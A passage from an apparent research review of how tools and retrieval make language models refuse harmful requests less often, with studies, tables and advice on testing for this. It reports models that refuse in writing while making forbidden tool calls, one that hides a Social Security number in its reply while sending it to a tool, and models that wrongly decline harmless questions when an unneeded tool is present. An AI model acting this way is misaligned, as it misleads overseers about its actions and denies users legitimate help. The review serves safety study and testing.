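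If only refusals that mentioned harm are counted, Llama's refusal rate in chat falls from 94% to 29%, and the drop between chat and being told to act shrinks from 84 points to 19. The true drop is likely smaller than 84 points, but it is probably well above 19 because unexplained refusals were three times as common for harmful requests as for harmless ones.

This problem matters much less for Qwen3-8B, which mentioned harm in about 96% of its chat responses to harmful requests. It refused 54% of the time when told to act, so its refusal rate fell by at least 42 points even on the stricter count.

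The scoring could also miss failures to refuse when the model has tools. A model would apparently be counted as refusing if it wrote harmful instructions in prose without calling the relevant function, or if it tried to help but got the function's name wrong. This matters most when tools are visible but the model has to answer in prose. Correcting for it would make the drop larger.

Llama's result also depends on letting it respond only once. On a broader set of AgentHarm requests, it refused 7.5% when judged on a single response and 31.6% when allowed to work through the whole task. For the other seven models, the two rates differed by about 7 points or less. Llama also performed poorly on the tasks, meeting all of AgentHarm's completion criteria in only 6% of the longer runs where it called a harmful tool. Llama had the largest drop, but these problems make its figure the least reliable.

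### Image-reading models

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the scoring problem by using the same judge, GPT-5.2, for responses produced with and without tools. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 97 of 100 responses. The study covers 11 models that can read images, including proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

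The tools let the models zoom in on an image, read text in it, label objects or run code on it. The harm is in the written answer, as with an ordinary chatbot, and not in any of these actions. In one example, Qwen3-VL refused a request about a door lock when it had no tools, but with tools it made five calls to study the image and then explained how to disable the lock.

The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 points across three benchmarks, from about 32% to 38%. It rose for every model on every benchmark. The table shows the five proprietary models and GLM-5V-Turbo, the open model with the largest increase.

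| Model | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% | 5.2 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% | 12.6 |

The proprietary models' average failure rate rose from 22.1% to 26.3%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so current figures may differ.

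The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the increase. In the main experiment, which used detailed instructions for examining an image step by step, the proprietary models' failure rate rose by 4.2 points. When the researchers replaced those instructions with a sentence or two, it still rose by 3.8 points. They also tested Google's own version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools, which failed 48.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. They couldn't control those tools, so the two versions may differ in other ways.

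Tools sometimes led a model to refuse a request that it didn't refuse without them. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only without tools and 96 only with them. Conditioned divergence would count the 228 and ignore the 96, so it can make the effect of tools look larger than the change in the overall refusal rate does.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The main studies report effects from about 2 points to more than 80, but they measure different things:

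| Study | What it measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Share of text refusals that come with a forbidden call | 1.0% to 79.3% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Share of chat refusals that become unsafe calls on a matched request | 9.8% to 51.9% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Drop in the refusal rate between chat and being told to act | 15.5 to 84.4 points |
| Takehi and colleagues | Rise in the share of harmful requests not refused | 2.3 to 12.6 points |

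The first two rows show shares of refusals, so they can't be compared directly with the changes in the last two. The last two differ partly because an AgentHarm tool carries out the harmful task, while a zoom tool only gives the model a closer view. The models also differ. Rodríguez and colleagues' largest drop came from a small model released in 2024, and Takehi and colleagues' smallest increase came from GPT-5.4.

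For a recent proprietary model with tools that only read or analyze things, an increase of a few points is probably the better guess. There is less evidence about recent proprietary models with tools that can act, but the GPT-5.2 results suggest that the problem can be much larger for them, at least when the system prompt encourages tool use.

### Whether the model still recognizes harm

A model with tools might refuse less often because it no longer detects that a request is harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference to give each new request a harm score.

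They then checked how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A value of 1 means that every harmful request scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, a score built from chat reached 0.95 on chat requests and 0.81 on requests with tools. Across the eight models, the chat-based score's results on requests with tools ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. So information about harm was still present in requests with tools, though it was usually a little harder to read.

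Giving the models tools raised the level of harm at which they refused requests. In chat, most of the models refused nearly everything in the harmful set, including requests with low harm scores. With tools, they seldom refused the low-scoring ones, and refusals became common only above a much higher score. Among the third of requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller for the requests with the highest scores, although it stayed large for Llama-3.1-8B.

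With tools enabled, the model appears to still detect harm but to need a stronger signal of it before refusing. Comparing the two settings assumes that a given score means the same thing in chat and with tools, which is hard to verify because tools change the model's activations in many ways at once. Researchers may also be able to read harm from the activations even if the model makes little use of that information when deciding what to do.

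Refusals were also easier to break when models had tools. The researchers ran the same automated attack on requests that a model had refused both with and without tools, and the attack generally succeeded sooner when the model had them.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Earlier research had found a pattern in models' activations that goes with refusing. Gupta and colleagues measured a similar pattern to see whether a weaker one causes the unsafe calls. The pattern was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models, all except Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely.

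They then ran the requests with tools again, but reset the signal to its strength in chat. This prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command-R and 90% in Gemma, usually by stopping the model from calling any tool. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. If the weaker signal were the whole explanation, the reset should have prevented nearly all the unsafe calls.

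The signal therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts. Even its link to refusing is uncertain, because removing the signal should make a model refuse less in chat, but Qwen and Gemma refused more.

Strengthening the signal beyond its chat level isn't a good fix either. A small boost cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing its ordinary tool use, but a boost large enough to remove nearly all the unsafe calls also removed about 90% of the harmless ones.

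### The format of tool schemas

A more specific explanation blames the format in which developers describe tools. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests in chat but only 3% as an agent. They then added the parts of an agent's input one at a time and measured how well the model's refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance:

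| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Chat with a long block of irrelevant text | 0.916 |
| Agent's role description added | 0.933 |
| Instructions for using tools also added | 0.891 |
| Tool schemas also added | 0.740 |
| Same, with the schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| Same, with the original format but nonsense words | 0.776 |

Adding the schemas caused most of the loss of separation, and length alone caused very little. Rewriting the schemas as ordinary text, with the same information about each tool, restored most of the separation, but keeping the format and replacing the meaningful words with nonsense did not. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

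The researchers suggest that training repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, so the format becomes a cue to act. That would fit Anthropic's account of optimizing Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own tool schemas, though Pan and colleagues examined the internals of only three small open models. It would also explain why just making the tools visible had such a large effect on the same Llama model in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment.

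If the format of tool schemas makes models less likely to refuse, developers can work around it. Pan and colleagues had the model judge each request alongside plain-text descriptions of the tools, and gave it the original schemas only if it judged the request safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check that kept the original format was less effective, so the added check alone doesn't explain the whole improvement.

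### Training on text and long tasks

Cartagena and Teixeira's broader explanation is that safety training mostly rewards models for what they write, so models may choose tool calls through a partly separate process that this training doesn't fully reach. GPT-5.2 tends to hide a Social Security number in its reply while sending it to a tool, which looks like evidence for this. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found that training models to refuse in plain text didn't reliably carry over to tool calls.

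However, the two processes can't be entirely separate. A few sentences of safety instructions raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls from 31% to 73%. Such a large effect would be strange if the model's handling of text had little to do with its tool calls.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that the original request gets lost as tool results pile up. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and became more common with each additional call. But a model that is going to refuse has little need to examine the image, so the calls may instead mean that it has already started to help.

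Repeating the original question and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. This supports the paper's explanation, but it also gave the model a second chance to answer. The content of the tool results seems to matter less, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to about as many failures as a real one.

Pan and colleagues' finding that length alone did little doesn't rule this out. They added irrelevant text before a single response, whereas the image-reading models built up a history of their own work. Both explanations could be right. Schemas may weaken refusals at the start of a task, and tool results may weaken them further as it goes on.

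### When tools make models decline more

Tools don't always make models more willing to help. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models harmless questions with and without a related tool that the models didn't need. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

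With a tool available, Flash-Lite answered only 23.4% of the questions correctly, even though it called the tool just 7.8% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast answered all of them. As with harmful requests, the effect depends heavily on the model.

These findings may be compatible if the list of tools changes how a model interprets its task. A model with a weather tool would treat a trivia question as out of scope, while one with an email tool would treat a harmful email as a task to complete. Nobody has tested this directly, but Paturi and colleagues found that a one-sentence system instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers.

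This also complicates safety testing. A model that declines a harmful request on the grounds that it can only discuss the weather will look safe, but it may carry out the same request once the developer adds a suitable tool.

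## How retrieval changes what a model will say

A model with a search tool can refuse a harmful request before it fetches a page or after it reads one. It may decline to fetch a page but still give a harmful answer from memory, or it may read a page and then refuse to answer.

### The decision to fetch a page

*Before Retrieval Begins* focuses on tool admission, the decision a model makes to call a tool before seeing what the tool returns. The researchers gave seven open models 296 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each request included the address of a real web page and an instruction to open the page and use it for the harmful task. The researchers picked the most helpful page they had for each task and used saved copies, so every model that opened a page read the same text.

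The models called the tool for 7.8% to 89.9% of the harmful requests. When asked to summarize the same pages instead, they called it at least 95% of the time, so they were able to use it.

Another model then scored every answer for harm, including answers the models wrote without opening the page. Total harm is the sum of two parts:

total harm = P(call) × P(harm after a call) + P(no call) × P(harm without a call)

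Mistral-7B shows why both parts matter. It called the tool for only 23 of the 296 requests, and all 23 answers were harmful. It made no call for the other 273 but gave harmful answers to 176 of them (64.5%) from its own knowledge:

(7.8% × 100%) + (92.2% × 64.5%) = 7.8% + 59.5% ≈ 67%

Mistral-7B was the third most harmful of the seven models, but a test that counted only harm after a call would rank it as the safest.

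| Model | Called the tool | Harmful answer after a call | Harmful answer without a call | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
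| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all requests, and they depend on a fairly low bar for harm. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. A 3 can mean related content without proper precautions. If only scores of 4 and 5 count, the harmful share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers after a call falls from 60% to 24%, while Mistral-7B's stays at 100%.

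Supplying an address might also make the models more likely to fetch. Without one, six of the seven models still came up with an address and called the tool for 16% to 58% of the harmful requests.

### What makes a model more or less likely to fetch

Whether a model calls a tool seems to depend more on the action a user asks for than on the topic. The researchers split 147 of the requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an action ("explain how to produce") and a detail ("step by step"). Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one, such as "describe", raised the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average. Making the topic neutral raised it by 8 points, and removing the detail by 7. These edits also changed how natural the requests sounded, so the 19 points may not all come from the change in meaning.

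A written refusal does not reliably indicate whether the model opened the page. In 33.6% of the harmful requests where a model called the tool, it also refused in writing in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same mismatch with tools that handle records. It is less serious here because opening a page is usually harmless in itself, and the model can still refuse after reading it.

A safety warning in the system prompt and a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls together reduced the average rate of harmful calls across six models from 57.4% to 43.2%. Hermes-3 improved most, from 78.7% to 42.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse.

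The researchers also trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. The training carried over well to tool use in three models. Harmful calls fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still opened the page for about 95% or more of the harmless requests. The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly. Granite and Mistral-7B, for example, stopped calling it for harmless requests. Each model was trained only once, so it's hard to know whether a better training recipe would have worked for those four.

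The language of a harmful request also affects whether a model calls the tool. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) translated the harmful requests into six languages and tested ten models. The average rate of tool calls rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the tool for 21% of the requests in English and 77% in Igbo. Across four commercial models, calls for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, while calls for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages, so a general increase in tool use in Igbo does not fully explain the difference.

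### Refusals with Wikipedia and web search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with open web search. The models could decide whether to search. For comparison, the researchers tested versions of the four open models that other developers had altered to remove refusals.

These are the refusal rates on SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents. The web results come from one of the study's two agent frameworks.

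| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety prompt | Refusals removed, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% | Not tested |

Every model refused less often with retrieval. A safety prompt instructed the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. This restored most of the lost refusals for Llama and GPT-4o-mini and about two-thirds for Gemma, but had no effect on Qwen or Mistral. In the other web framework, the prompt fully restored Llama's refusal rate, to 82%.

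Larger models' scores fell less. With retrieval from Wikipedia, the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) dropped from 82% to 24% on SafeArena, and the largest (27 billion) dropped from 91% to 70%.

The paper's abstract goes further than these results, stating that agents built on safety-trained models often behave more unsafely than models without refusals. In the main comparison, none of the Wikipedia or web agents refused harmful requests less often than the altered version of the same model. In an extra test, a Llama agent that searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of keywords did refuse less often, rejecting 36% of the SafeArena tasks compared with 54% for the altered version. The claim fits the study's questions about stereotypes better. Llama with web search refused 46% of one set, compared with 74% for its altered version.

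But some of the lost refusals in that part of the study may be improvements, because refusing isn't always the right response to those questions. One asks whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, which a model with access to Wikipedia can answer with statistics.

Yu and colleagues also found that access to a single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop, and that ten documents and repeated searches added little. They conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. Their experiment can't quite show this, because going from no retrieval to one document also added a tool and agent instructions.

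### Safe models with safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested a simpler setup with no tool, in which the model made no decisions about retrieval. Ordinary software found five Wikipedia paragraphs for each question and put them in the prompt, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When asked 5,592 harmful questions, eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs than without them.

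The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful information. To check, the researchers had two models read the paragraphs, and labeled a paragraph unsafe if both models flagged it. For 94.7% of the questions, all five paragraphs were safe. The table shows how often five of the models gave unsafe answers:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
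| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents were far more likely than safe ones to lead to an unsafe answer, but they were rarely retrieved. Out of 1,000 questions to Llama-3-8B, about 947 would come with safe documents, and the model would answer 75 of those unsafely. It would also answer about 17 of the other 53 unsafely. Roughly four in five of its unsafe answers would therefore be to questions that came with safe documents.

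Gemma-7B's apparent improvement in safety came from being bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions even when given documents containing the answers, and its refusals usually stated that the documents had no relevant information.

The researchers found two ways safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes a model used the information for a new purpose, as when one drew on a document about police tracking cars by GPS to advise a user on evading pursuit. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

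The GPS example also shows why it is hard to call a document "safe". The document is harmless to most readers but useful to someone fleeing the police. The labeling was also lenient, because a paragraph counted as safe even if one of the two models flagged it.

### Documents that contain the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, avoid this problem by choosing the documents themselves. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't, and with random documents on subjects such as birds and gardens. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to the harmful question:

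| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, since some of the questions concern historical events, so the researchers also had three safety classifiers rate the answers. The classifiers rated every model's answers most harmful when the model had been given the correct answer. Documents on the same topic left the ratings for Gemma, Llama and Ministral at about their usual level or below it. Phi's answers became slightly more harmful, and Qwen's became clearly more harmful. In one case Qwen wrote that the documents didn't explain how to disperse a chemical agent, then explained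 it anyway. It had refused the same question when it had no documents.

This partly contradicts An and colleagues, who found that safe documents made most models less safe. One possible reason is that some of their "safe" paragraphs contained useful pieces of an answer. The two studies also used different models and questions.

### Pages that argue against the harmful act

Warnings about a harmful act can make a model more likely to help with it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) built HarmURLBench, which matches 1,405 web pages to 320 harmful requests. They rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (directly helps with it). They then had eight open models fetch the pages and carry out the requests, and scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5.

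| What the model read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| Off-topic pages | 1.72 |
| Relevant pages that oppose the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant pages that directly help | 2.91 |

Seven of the eight models scored higher with an opposing page than with no page. For example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat with no page, but wrote a detailed one when given a fire warden's page about evacuating a building and reporting incidents.

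The threat can't have come from the page, which contained nothing like it. The researchers suggest that reading about a topic brings up related knowledge the model already has. When they masked the topic-specific words but kept the page's opposing tone, the model went back to refusing.

This seems to conflict with Indira Saravanan and Fraser, who found that related documents usually did little harm if they didn't contain the answer. The type of request may explain the difference. A model can write a bomb threat without looking anything up, so a page on the topic only has to make it less likely to refuse. But when asked a factual question about an explosive, a model that doesn't find the answer in the documents may report that it isn't there.

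How the page reaches the model also affects the score. Pasting a page into the prompt, with no tool, raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.47. Having the model fetch the page itself in response to the harmful request raised it to 2.66, so most of the increase came from the text and a smaller part from using the tool.

The researchers attribute the smaller part to "commitment bias", meaning that a model that has started on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to stop. When they had the model fetch the page first and made the harmful request in a later turn, the score fell to 2.44. About a third of that improvement may come just from the extra turn. A developer could copy this design when the user supplies a link, but it would be harder with an ordinary search, because the model needs the request to choose what to look for.

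### Why retrieval weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed three main causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Yu and colleagues and An and colleagues both suggest that a retrieval system's instructions to find and summarize information may make the model less likely to consider whether it should help at all. Training can strengthen the effect. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B purely to answer questions accurately raised its rate of harmful answers on one test set from 27% to 36%. But instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models became safer when given random documents with similar instructions.

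A model can give a harmful answer more easily when the prompt already contains the information. This explanation has the strongest support, since the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were all most harmful when a document contained the answer. Relevant text can also affect the output without containing the answer, as the fire warden's page did.

Safety training mostly uses short conversations, so a prompt full of documents may differ from what the model saw in that training. An and colleagues found that adding more documents led to more unsafe answers. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because random documents also make the prompt longer, and they produced the safest answers. Extra documents probably matter because they add more relevant text.

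If relevance is the main cause, developers can't remove it without making search useless. Filtering out dangerous material doesn't help much. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the trained agent's rate of harmful answers was 36%. Blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31%, and removing unsafe documents instead lowered it to 35%.

Safety training designed for search worked far better. It rewarded the agent for safe, helpful answers and safe search queries as well as for accuracy, and the agent's rate of harmful answers fell to 0.2%. The agent was just as accurate on a standard set of trivia questions. It searched for 5% of harmful requests instead of 69%. A smaller model improved less, from 64% to 15%.

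Letting the model choose whether to search also seems safer than always giving it documents. Before any extra training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gave harmful answers to 14% of the requests without retrieval, 27% when it could choose to search, and 51% when it always received documents.

### Commercial models

Warning pages had much less effect on most of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested in the HarmURLBench study. The pages raised the harm scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61.

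Pages that directly help are a harder test. *Before Retrieval Begins* includes results for three commercial models:

| Model | Opened the page | Harmful answers among those | Harmful answers after a call, as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 36.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 43.8% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 77.9% | 29.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best mainly because it opened fewer pages. The last column leaves out harmful answers that models gave without opening the page, so the models' total harm could be higher.

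Commercial models can also give harmful answers more often after retrieving a page when the user writes in a language other than English. In the translation study, Nawal and colleagues found that the average rate of harmful answers after retrieval rose from 47% in English to 67% in Chinese and Hindi across four models. Translating only the retrieved page had no consistent effect, so the language of the request matters more than the language of the page.

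These experiments used the researchers' own fetching tools and saved pages. A commercial search product has its own ranking, filters and instructions, which could make it safer or less safe. In the closest result for a finished product, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's Operator refused 79% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 97% for a baseline without tools. Operator had its own safety training and could do much more than search, so retrieval may not have caused the difference.

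Providers' terms of service can also deter independent researchers from testing commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left these models out because asking them the harmful questions would have violated those terms.

### When retrieval makes a model more cautious

Retrieval sometimes makes a model decline more often, but not necessarily because the request is harmful. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents when it had no documents. When it was given random documents, it replied that they were about gardening and didn't cover the subject. Both answers are safe, but the second doesn't suggest that the model would refuse if a later search found a page that answers the question.

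A model's weak language skills can also look like caution. Nawal and colleagues examined harmless answers that four small models gave when they had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were real refusals, and about half either cited the language as a problem or were unusable.

Retrieval can also disrupt some attacks. An and colleagues used an automated method to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions it had refused. Most of these strings stopped working once the prompt included retrieved documents. The protection was limited because strings the researchers developed with documents in the prompt worked better.

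Search usually makes models worse at another kind of caution, admitting that a question has no answer. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests models on unanswerable multi-step questions, such as those with missing information. Search led models to abandon 20% to 67% of the correct refusals they had made without it, and corrected only 4% to 17% of their failures to refuse.

The search tool itself can help models abstain when a question is unanswerable. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a tool that can decline to return results and explain why. With this tool, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer unanswerable questions more than three times as often, and were just as accurate on answerable ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the explanation and answered from memory. For those models, the researchers recommend putting the instruction to abstain in the system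 prompt.

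## How developers can test for a policy shift

Some policy shifts don't appear in the settings, so a developer who suspects one also needs a paired test, which means running the same requests under two configurations and comparing the results request by request. For example, suppose the developer of the insurance assistant described earlier, which looks up claims and sends emails, wants to add web search.

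### List what should apply

The first step is to list every configuration a user can reach and the checks that should run at each intervention point. In the invented list below, the "main guardrail" blocks violent content rated medium or higher, plus Social Security numbers in answers.

| Configuration | User input | Tool call | Tool response | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Main guardrail | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist | Main guardrail |
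| Claim lookup | Main guardrail | Customer's own claims only | Check for hidden instructions | Main guardrail |
| Email | Main guardrail | Block Social Security numbers, ask the user | No check | Main guardrail |
| Web search | Main guardrail | Block Social Security numbers | Check for hidden instructions, block violence rated high | Main guardrail |

Writing "blocks medium and above" is safer than writing "set to Medium", because a setting's name can be ambiguous, as Microsoft's labels are. The list should also include the model version, the system prompt, the API and the SDK version, because a change in any of them can change the results.

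The developer then compares the list with what is deployed. If an agent's behavior doesn't match its guardrail, Microsoft recommends checking the assigned guardrail in the Foundry portal or through the SDK. On Amazon's platform, some checks may be in an AWS gateway policy outside the agent, so a developer who lists only the model's guardrail would miss them.

A response can also show which guardrail ran, because Bedrock's record of a check can include the guardrail's identifier and version, according to AWS's *GuardrailAssessment*. A developer who edits a guardrail could then see whether the application is still using the old version, which is a common mistake.

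### Run four versions of each request

A simple comparison of "tools off" with "tools on" mixes several changes together. Four versions, or arms, help separate them:

| Arm | Setup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The request alone | Insurance question |
| Irrelevant tool | A tool is declared but has nothing to do with the request | Currency converter |
| Relevant tool | A suitable tool is available, and the model decides whether to use it | Web search |
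| Called tool | The model has called the suitable tool and received a result | Web search with a saved page |

Comparing "no tool" with "irrelevant tool" isolates the effect of declaring any tool. This comparison would catch a fault like the Gemini reset, which didn't depend on the model searching. It also picks up the effects of the schema's format and of instructions the provider adds for tool use, but it can't separate these causes from one another.

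Comparing "irrelevant tool" with "relevant tool" shows what changes when the model has a way to carry out the request. The last comparison, between "relevant tool" and "called tool", shows the effect of calling the tool and reading the result.

Published studies have used parts of this design. When Rodríguez and colleagues made tools visible, they always showed the harmful task's own functions alongside seven generic tools, so their results don't show the effect of the generic tools alone. Paturi and colleagues tested unneeded tools, but only with harmless questions.

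The irrelevant tool should be unrelated to the test questions. With the related tools that Paturi and colleagues used, the number of questions models answered tended to fall most when the tool's function was closest to the question. For example, with a tool for definite integrals available, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals. A model may also use a tool that it doesn't need, as Llama 3.3 70B did in 76% of trials. The developer should mark these runs because they don't show the effect of an unused tool.

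For the "called tool" arm, it is better to insert the same ready-made tool call and saved page into the conversation for every request than to split the "relevant tool" results by whether the model called the tool. Splitting the results is misleading because the model chose which requests to search for, and the two groups probably differ in other ways. Inserting the call removes the model's chance to refuse before searching, but the "relevant tool" arm already covers that decision.

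Everything else should stay the same across the arms, including the system prompt, the API and the filter settings. If the tool requires a different API, the developer should run the "no tool" arm through that API too. The wording of instructions can also affect the result, so Rodríguez and colleagues wrote three versions of each and averaged the results.

### Choose requests and score actions

A test needs harmless requests to detect a policy that has become too strict. The insurance developer might pair "Email me my neighbor's claim" with "Email me my own claim". The policy has become stricter if the assistant starts refusing both requests, and looser if it starts carrying out both.

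*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a system prompt that told agents to stop and ask before certain changes, such as those affecting outside systems. On 115 tasks, GPT-5.4's rate of side-effect violations fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. Both results matter because a developer who measured only completed tasks would think the prompt had simply made the agent worse.

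The developer also has to score actions separately from words, because models sometimes refuse in writing while making the forbidden call. For each run, the log should show:

- whether the model's text refused, answered safely or gave harmful help
- which tools the model tried to call, and with what arguments
- whether each call was allowed under the rules
- whether the call went through

The test should use fake tools that record calls without sending emails or changing real records. Harmful text counts as a failure even if the model never calls a tool.

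A developer who counts only completed actions can underestimate how often a model tries to break the rules. In the simulated bank that Yu and colleagues built, Llama 3.1 tried to break the transfer rules in 82% of one group of tests but succeeded in 41%. The software blocked forbidden transfers in some tests and allowed them in others. Since 41 is exactly half of 82, the gap is probably due to the blocking rather than to caution by the model.

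### Read the evidence in each response

A developer can't tell from an apology alone whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. In an example from AWS's documentation, a Bedrock guardrail that blocks the topic of heavy metal returns "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." The developer wrote this message in advance, though it reads like a refusal by the model. The response also contains the stop reason "guardrail_intervened" and a count of zero input and output tokens, which suggests that the model never ran.

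Providers record these outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Gemini | Bedrock guardrail | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks | "blockReason" for a request, "SAFETY" or another filter code for a response | Stop reason "guardrail_intervened" | Stop reason "refusal", or error 400 if the input fails a validation check |
| The model refuses | Ordinary text with the code "STOP" | Ordinary text, no intervention recorded | Ordinary text |

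The "STOP" code means only that the model finished normally. Google confirms that its image models return this code when they refuse a request, and the code has the same meaning in its text models. A program that counts filter codes will therefore miss every refusal. Searching only for apologies is also inaccurate, because it counts some filter blocks as refusals.

Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" means that a classifier intervened, not that the model declined. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that such a response arrives with the HTTP success code 200, so software that monitors only errors won't detect it. The response also includes a category, such as "cyber". For agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* recommends reading the stop reason from the result message, where it appears whether the run succeeded or failed.

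Two features of the Claude API can distort a paired test. If developers set blocked requests to be retried on another Claude model, the user gets a normal answer and the block is easy to miss. Developers should turn this off during the test or record which model answered. Also, if a conversation continues after a classifier block without a reset, the blocks continue. Each test request should start a new conversation, because otherwise one block could be counted several times.

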